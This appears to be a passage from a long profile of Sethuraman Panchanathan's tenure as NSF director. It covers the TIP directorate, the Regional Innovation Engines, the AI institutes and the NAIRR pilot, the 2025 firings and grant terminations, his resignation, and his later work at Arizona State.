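Bement's worry deserves a second look because TIP developed while the NSF's budget was shrinking. Under the protective clause in the original bill, it could not have received any money in 2022 or 2024. But if TIP took money from basic science under Panchanathan, it did not take much. TIP had $618 million in 2024, less than a fifth of the $3.35 billion authorized for it. The NSF spent about $246 million that year on small-business grants, which the law sets as a fixed share of research funds and which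 the agency had made long before TIP took them over. The rest of TIP's money, about $372 million, also included some funding for older programs and equaled about 5 percent of the agency's main research account.

### The Regional Innovation Engines

TIP's largest new venture was the Regional Innovation Engines, a program meant to build industries around research in places that have mostly missed out on the technology boom. The case for crediting the NSF with the idea is stronger for this program than for TIP itself. The NSF had asked for up to 20 such centers, under another name, in its budget request for 2022. It opened the competition in May 2022, three months before the CHIPS and Science Act authorized the program.

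A university, nonprofit or company leads each bid, with partners from across its region. In its second call for proposals, NSF (2024) also invited tribal nations and state and local governments to lead. The agency then found that the act did not allow this and had to apologize to the affected teams. Bidders send a letter of intent and a preliminary proposal, and only those the agency invites may submit a full proposal.

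A winner gets up to $15 million for the first two years and can get up to $160 million over ten. It must appoint a full-time chief executive within six months. The NSF reviews each Engine every year and can end the award if the Engine fails. Funding for years three to five, and then for years six to ten, depends on performance.

Nearly 700 groups sent in outlines for the first round. In January 2024 Panchanathan announced ten winners spanning 18 states, working on subjects from semiconductors in Florida to textiles in North Carolina. NSF put the potential investment at nearly $1.6 billion, but it had committed only $150 million.

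One of the ten Engines failed almost at once. El Paso Matters (2024) reported that the University of Texas at El Paso, which led a defense and aerospace Engine, had found "incorrect statements" in its own proposal. The proposal had committed resources that the university did not have, and the NSF's reviewers had missed this. The NSF suspended the award in April 2024 and canceled it in August 2025. According to Open Campus (2025), nobody spent any of the $15 million. The second call for proposals, also released in April 2024, requires a senior official of the lead organization to put its promised support in writing.

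The Engines program continued after his directorship. In May 2026 NSF began extending eight of the nine Engines remaining from the first round, with $45 million planned for each over three years, according to Brookings' *With new funding, NSF’s Regional Innovation Engines are attempting to expand*. In July NSF named 12 new Engines and said that the nine had drawn more than $2 billion in matching commitments on $135 million of federal money. Those commitments are only promises, and some of the money might have gone to the same regions anyway. Brookings, whose study NSF paid for, thought it too early to identify long-term results.

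Panchanathan had described the first awards as a commitment to "enable innovation anywhere". Brookings found that each stage of the first competition moved away from regions with very strong research bases or very little economic need, and that the winners had a middling research base and some need. The 2026 winners lean toward stronger research bases, according to Brookings' *New awards signal the expansion of the place-based federal investment era*. That is probably sensible if the aim is to produce industries, but it is narrower than the commitment Panchanathan described.

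### AI institutes and shared computing

The NSF set up 27 AI institutes while Panchanathan was director, in fields such as agriculture, weather, education and astronomy. Each is a group of universities working on one theme. The agency and its partners, which include the Department of Agriculture and some companies, publish the themes and invite proposals. The proposals go through merit review, and a winning team typically gets about $20 million over five years. At that rate, 27 institutes would cost $540 million, which is consistent with ASU's figure of more than half a billion dollars from the NSF and its partners.

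He inherited this program. The NSF opened the first competition in October 2019, before his nomination, and named the first seven winners two months after he arrived. He continued to expand the program under two administrations.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot opened in January 2024 to help university researchers, who often cannot afford the computing that large AI models need. Applicants describe their project and the resources it requires. Reviewers assess the requests, and the program matches successful ones with available resources, such as time on government supercomputers or cloud computing and model access that companies donate. The NSF had done something similar during the pandemic, when it joined the Department of Energy and industry to give COVID researchers access to powerful computers.

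Panchanathan did not originate the National AI Research Resource pilot either. Congress ordered a study of such a resource in a law that took effect in January 2021, and Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the NSF to start a pilot within 90 days. Panchanathan brought in ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners and got the pilot running by the deadline.

Both parties in Congress have been willing to keep the resource. For 2026 the Senate's appropriations committee proposed $30 million for the pilot and the House's proposed $25 million. These are small sums for AI computing, and in January 2026 the resource was still a pilot. The Trump administration requested $655 million for AI research in general at the NSF in 2026, 3 percent more than in 2024, while proposing to cut the agency's total budget by more than half.

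### What he said about AI

Panchanathan came to AI through work on disability, and he described it mainly as a way to help people. "When technology is your companion, it frees you up to do creative, artistic things," he said in a 2020 NSF profile, *Leader of AI breakthroughs, champion of innovation and inclusivity*. He liked to cite Stephen Hawking, who spoke through a machine, as proof of what people and machines could do together.

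As director, Panchanathan publicly expressed concern about who would get to use AI. In Oregon he said that if progress depended on resources, only "a few companies and a few institutions at best" could move forward, and that the answer was to "democratize the access". He also reminded the audience that the NSF had funded AI for six decades, including the years when most people had given up on it.

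He did not raise AI regulation, loss of human control or catastrophic risk in the Oregon speech or in his long 2021 interview with Issues in Science and Technology. His silence on risk is more surprising than his silence on regulation, because the NSF is not a regulator and AI risk was widely discussed by 2024.

In 2023, under Panchanathan, the NSF started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an AI safety research program of about $20 million, with support from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The agency sought ways to show that a machine learning system will stay safe, even in conditions its designers did not foresee, and welcomed work on reading a model's internal logic to find unexpected behavior. The program was an early federal effort on the subject, but its budget was about what one AI institute cost.

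### Antarctica, telescopes and diversity grants

The most serious complaint of these years came from women at the US Antarctic stations, which the NSF runs through contractors. In an assessment that the agency commissioned and published in 2022, 59 percent of women said they had experienced harassment or assault there. The NSF responded with a new office for complaints, a confidential advocate for victims and a 24-hour helpline. Some women later said their employers had still played down their reports. The problem predated Panchanathan's directorship, but workers at the stations had to live with it while the NSF worked to fix it.

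The stations were also wearing out. Committees in both houses of Congress later complained that the NSF had paused field research in Antarctica and delayed two large physics projects there. The Senate's committee also noted that modernization was years behind schedule.

Astronomers had a different complaint, about the delay in funding giant telescopes. In 2021 their ten-year survey of priorities recommended that the NSF help build two, the Giant Magellan in Chile and the Thirty Meter, planned for Hawaii. In February 2024 the National Science Board recommended a limit of $1.6 billion, too little for both, and asked the agency how it would choose. Panchanathan appointed an outside panel, but he left office without a public choice between them. The delay risked leaving American astronomers behind Europe, which was already building a larger telescope. The agency cited cost with good reason, since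 $1.6 billion was nearly seven times its entire 2024 construction budget of $234 million.

Republicans objected to what they saw as politics in NSF grants. In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz's committee staff listed 3,483 awards, worth more than $2 billion, that they said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion or other left-wing ideas. The list was a crude way to identify such grants, because applicants in any field had reason to use that language, whatever their research was about. Federal law requires the NSF to weigh a project's benefits to society, and names "expanding participation of women and individuals from underrepresented groups" as one goal. The agency has long cited this mandate, which was a good defense of the individual grants but a weaker one of Panchanathan, who had gone beyond the legal minimum and made reaching the "missing millions" a central mission of the agency.

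## The cuts of 2025, his resignation and his return to Arizona

Three months after Cruz's staff published their list, Trump returned to the White House and signed executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. In late January 2025 the NSF stopped reviewing proposals for several weeks. It also froze money for existing grants while its staff checked whether the grants complied with the orders, according to NPR's *National Science Foundation fires roughly 10% of its workforce* (2025). The freeze was temporary, but in March NSF staff were still searching grants for terms that might relate to DEI.

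### The February firings

The administration also told agencies to fire nearly all their probationary employees, who are usually new to their jobs and have less protection against dismissal. Probation at the NSF had lasted one year, but on January 20 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the government, directed that many federal employees serve two. The NSF then moved some permanent employees back to probation. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes the agency's headquarters, protested to Panchanathan. In *Beyer Letter re NSF Terminations* (2025), he called the change "an unjustified extension of probation" that contradicted the agency's own policy.

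The NSF fired 168 people on Tuesday, February 18. The agency's spokesman, Mike England, wrote in an email that day that the dismissals were "effective today" (Bravender, 2025, *Science agency fires 168 employees*). England at first described everyone fired as probationary. He later raised the total to 170, made up of 86 probationary employees and 84 part-time experts (Zhang, 2025, *NSF Begins Reinstating Some Probationary Employees After Mass Layoffs*).

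Micah Cheatham, the chief management officer, announced the firings at a 10 a.m. meeting, held on Zoom and in person. The employees had to stop work by 1 p.m. and clear their desks by the end of the day, and they received no severance pay. They could resign instead, to keep a firing off their résumés, but would then lose unemployment payments. The notices to probationary staff cited their performance, but several of these employees told NPR they had excellent records, including awards from the director.

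The administration had not asked for all of these firings. Cheatham told the meeting that firing the experts was "completely at the agency's discretion", and that it seemed only fair if probationary staff had to go. He also said that managers had been asked which people were critical to the agency's mission and had named more than half of them, which was "too many." These remarks come from a transcript obtained by E&E News, whose report Scientific American republished as *National Science Foundation Mass Firings Go Beyond Trump's Orders, Sparking Outrage*.

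Panchanathan had ordered the firings but did not attend, according to people who were there. One program director complained in an email to the whole agency that Panchanathan "couldn't even show up". A business operations manager wrote of "cowardliness at the top" and called on the leadership to resign.

On February 27 a federal judge ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to make layoffs. On March 3 Panchanathan ordered the reinstatement of 84 of the 86 probationary employees, with back pay, Zhang (2025) reported in *NSF Reinstating Probationary Employees*. The agency had already started taking back veterans, military spouses and people with disabilities. The order did not cover the experts, who also numbered 84. About 120 other employees were due to leave the same day under a government-wide offer that let them resign and keep their pay through September.

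| Group | People | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Probationary staff fired on February 18 | 86 | 84 reinstated |
| Part-time experts fired on February 18 | 84 | Not covered by the reinstatement |
| Probationary staff spared on February 18 | About 23 | Kept their jobs |
| Staff who accepted the resignation offer | About 120 | Due to leave on March 3 |

The last two numbers come from the employees' union, and the agency's leaders did not confirm the number of resignations. If the union was right, the NSF lost about 206 people even after the reinstatement, about 12 percent of its staff of roughly 1,700. The experts had helped program officers run merit review and manage awards, so the remaining staff had to take over their work.

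### How the NSF ended grants

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, began work inside the NSF in April. Zhang (2025), in *NSF Director Resigns Amid Mass Grant Cuts, Looming Layoffs*, wrote that its arrival appeared to have set off the next round of cuts. On April 18 the agency announced that it was ending grants related to DEI or to research on misinformation. In a post on X that day, DOGE put the number at 402. The California television station KEYT reported that the canceled grants were worth more than $230 million, or roughly $570,000 each on average. DOGE also drove a new freeze on grants, according to Buntz (2025), in *NSF chief quits as DOGE drives 55% budget cut and grant freeze*.

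The NSF stated that the grants no longer "effectuate" the agency's priorities, wording that the Trump administration had used as a legal basis for ending active awards. The agency did not have to show that a researcher had misused money or done poor work. Since it sets its own priorities, it could approve a project after merit review, change the priorities and then cancel the project for not matching them. In one termination notice, the NSF called the decision final and not subject to appeal. A researcher objected that agencies must give grant holders a chance to contest a termination and submit information.

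Under the new policy, the NSF would no longer fund efforts to reach people on the basis of race, sex, religion or other characteristics protected by discrimination law. Projects could still try to widen participation in science, but only through activities "open and available to all Americans". They could favor people by region, income, career stage or type of college, as long as this did not indirectly favor a protected group. The agency also would not fund research that others could use to infringe Americans' free speech by promoting "a preferred narrative" on public issues.

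This policy was hard to reconcile with the legal goal of widening participation by women and underrepresented groups, which only Congress can change. The NSF acknowledged the goal and argued that programs open to everyone could serve it. That reading is possible, because the law does not say how to reach the goal or require the agency to keep any particular grant, but it is strained, because Congress named these groups and the agency was now refusing to fund work aimed at them. The NSF said it would continue programs that Congress had created for specific groups if lawmakers "prioritized" them in the agency's annual funding, which left the decision to Congress.

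Under the policy, the NSF could still pursue the parts of Panchanathan's "missing millions" mission that concerned regions, incomes and small colleges, including the aim behind his GRANTED program, but not the part that concerned race. The policy would also have allowed the research he had led at ASU. The NSF gave technology for disabled people as an example of work that could still restrict who it recruited, as CUbiC had done when it tested devices with blind participants.

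### Why he left

Panchanathan resigned on April 24, effective the same day. News reports said he had 16 months of his six-year term left, although a six-year term starting on his first day in June 2020 would have ended in 14 months. As late as the end of 2024, he had said he planned to finish the term, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Director Sethuraman Panchanathan Resigns*.

In his public statement, he wrote that he had done all he could "to advance the critical mission of the agency" and that it was time for new leadership. He thanked Congress, the staff and both presidents he had served. He called the NSF an extremely important investment and warned that the country must not lose its competitive edge.

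He was a little franker in a letter to the staff. He wrote that the NSF had always been efficient but had still taken on the challenge of finding more savings, and that "a thoughtful approach to efficiencies and investments is incredibly important." He left the mentions of efficiency out of the public version, as Nextgov/FCW's *NSF director resigns* (2025) pointed out. His remark about a thoughtful approach reads like a mild protest against cuts he did not consider thoughtful, but he did not name any cut or blame anyone.

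The journal Science, which broke the news, reported that Trump was about to propose a 55 percent cut to the NSF's budget and that DOGE had asked Panchanathan for a plan to lay off half the staff. Employees learned of both plans the day before he resigned, according to Buntz.

On May 2, eight days after Panchanathan left, the White House published a preliminary request to cut $4.7 billion, more than half, from the agency's budget of about $9 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation* (2025). Press reports are the source for the demand to halve the staff, but it is consistent with public orders. On February 26 the White House told agencies to plan "large-scale" staff reductions and submit a full list of job cuts by April 14. E&E News had already reported in February that the NSF expected to lose up to half its workforce. Panchanathan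 had faced that prospect for two months, so it cannot by itself explain why he left when he did.

The cuts are still by far the most likely reason he resigned. He had intended to stay, and no other reason for changing his mind has emerged. The exact circumstances of his resignation remain unknown. No published document shows that he refused an order or that the White House forced him out, and he may simply have decided that he could no longer do the job.

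### Did he resist too little?

The leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee praised Panchanathan when he resigned. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, thanked him for having "worked tirelessly to broaden participation in STEM fields" while protecting merit review, although six days earlier the agency had begun canceling grants because they aimed to broaden participation. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, credited him with "an era of great progress" and blamed Trump for undoing it.

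Lofgren had been much harsher on the day of the firings. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Committee Leaders Lofgren and Stevens Statement on NSF Employee Firings by DOGE* (2025), she and Haley Stevens wrote that the NSF's leaders "have failed American science by not standing up to DOGE" and demanded that Panchanathan reverse the firings. Democrats on the committee also urged the National Science Board to speak out before the agency did itself more damage.

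In February, Neal Lane, who directed the NSF from 1993 to 1998, called the firings "a waste of resources." He later commended Panchanathan's leadership in adversity, according to Briefly's *Hundreds more NSF grants terminated after agency director resigns*. His praise concerned the pressure Panchanathan was under. An NSF official had made a similar argument at the February meeting, apologizing to the fired workers and telling them that the leadership was following orders.

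That defense works better for some decisions than for others. The president can replace an NSF director who refuses to cooperate, so Panchanathan would probably have lost his job without saving the grants or the budget if he had openly defied the administration. Once the court ruling gave him legal grounds, he took back nearly all the probationary staff within four days. But the same ruling weakens the claim that he was only following orders, since OPM had no power to order those firings. The agency also chose to fire the 84 experts without being ordered to, and he did not bring them back in March.

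His absence from the meeting did less practical harm, but it is hard to excuse, because he could have faced the people he was firing without defying anyone.

### The NSF since his resignation

Brian Stone, Panchanathan's chief of staff, took over his duties. The agency renewed its offer of paid resignations and warned the staff of "future restructuring, staffing reductions, and constrained budget environments". It canceled hundreds more grants within days, and announced another 344 terminations on the day the White House published its budget request. By October 2026 it had ended more than a thousand grants on top of the first 400, according to *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026).

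Congress did not accept the budget cut. In November 2026, Quinn (2026), in *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?*, still put the agency's usual annual budget at $9 billion. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, reviewed 20 years of the agency's dealings with Washington and concluded that its standing in the executive branch had collapsed, while the congressional committees that fund it "never stopped defending it". Widder has spent a career making the case for the NSF, but also criticized its supporters. Congress had the power to reject the proposed cut that probably helped drive Panchanathan out in April 2025, but its support for the agency's budget could not prevent the firings and canceled grants, which needed no congressional vote.

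The NSF has not had a confirmed director since Panchanathan left. Trump announced Jim O'Neill as his choice in February 2026 and formally nominated him on March 2. O'Neill had been deputy secretary of health and human services and acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where he advanced the administration's disputed changes to childhood vaccine recommendations. Earlier, he worked as an investor, including for a Thiel Foundation fund that backed early attempts to commercialize research. He would have been the first NSF director who was neither a scientist nor an engineer.

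Scientific organizations asked for a public hearing, but the Senate never scheduled one. Its health committee planned to vote on O'Neill on November 18. Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman, had said the week before that he was undecided. On the morning of the 18th, he announced he would not support the nomination, and the committee called off the vote, as Knott (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Cancels Vote on NSF Director*. The senators never voted O'Neill down, although the health news site STAT wrote that the panel had "rejected" him, according to Political Wire's *Bill Cassidy Cancels Vote On Trump Nominee* (2026).

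Cassidy complained that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science" at the CDC, and House Democrats had made a similar criticism of Panchanathan. The nomination has little time left, because Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, 2027. Stone plans to leave at the end of 2026, and the acting chief of staff, Rebecca Keiser, planned to leave in October. The agency told staff that it would work with the White House to find another acting director if the Senate had not confirmed O'Neill by January 1.

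### Back at Arizona State

Panchanathan returned to ASU in May 2025 as a professor but was no longer responsible for the university's research. He told ASU that his immediate mission was to keep arguing, as he had at the NSF, that science and technology are important to American competitiveness.

His main proposal is an "AI enterprise", and he thinks ASU could lay the groundwork for a model within five years. He avoids the word "university" because it makes people think of four-year degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, and he wants something that will "completely transform how people learn, live and contribute". It would teach at three levels, which he calls AI literacy, competency and expertise. The proposal continues his effort at the NSF to spread access to AI, but is meant for a wider public than the NAIRR pilot serves. It was still an ambition when he described it, and he gave no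 courses, costs or enrollment targets.

He also wants closer ties between ASU and India, in teaching and in research with industry. ASU enrolls more students from India than any other American university and has over 12,600 Indian alumni. India awarded him the Padma Shri, a national civilian honor, in the month he returned to Arizona.

In 2026 the National Academy of Engineering gave him its Arthur M. Bueche Award for dedication to science and technology. He was the first Indian American to receive it, according to *Sethuraman Panchanathan wins National Academy of Engineering's Bueche Award* (Kumar, 2026).
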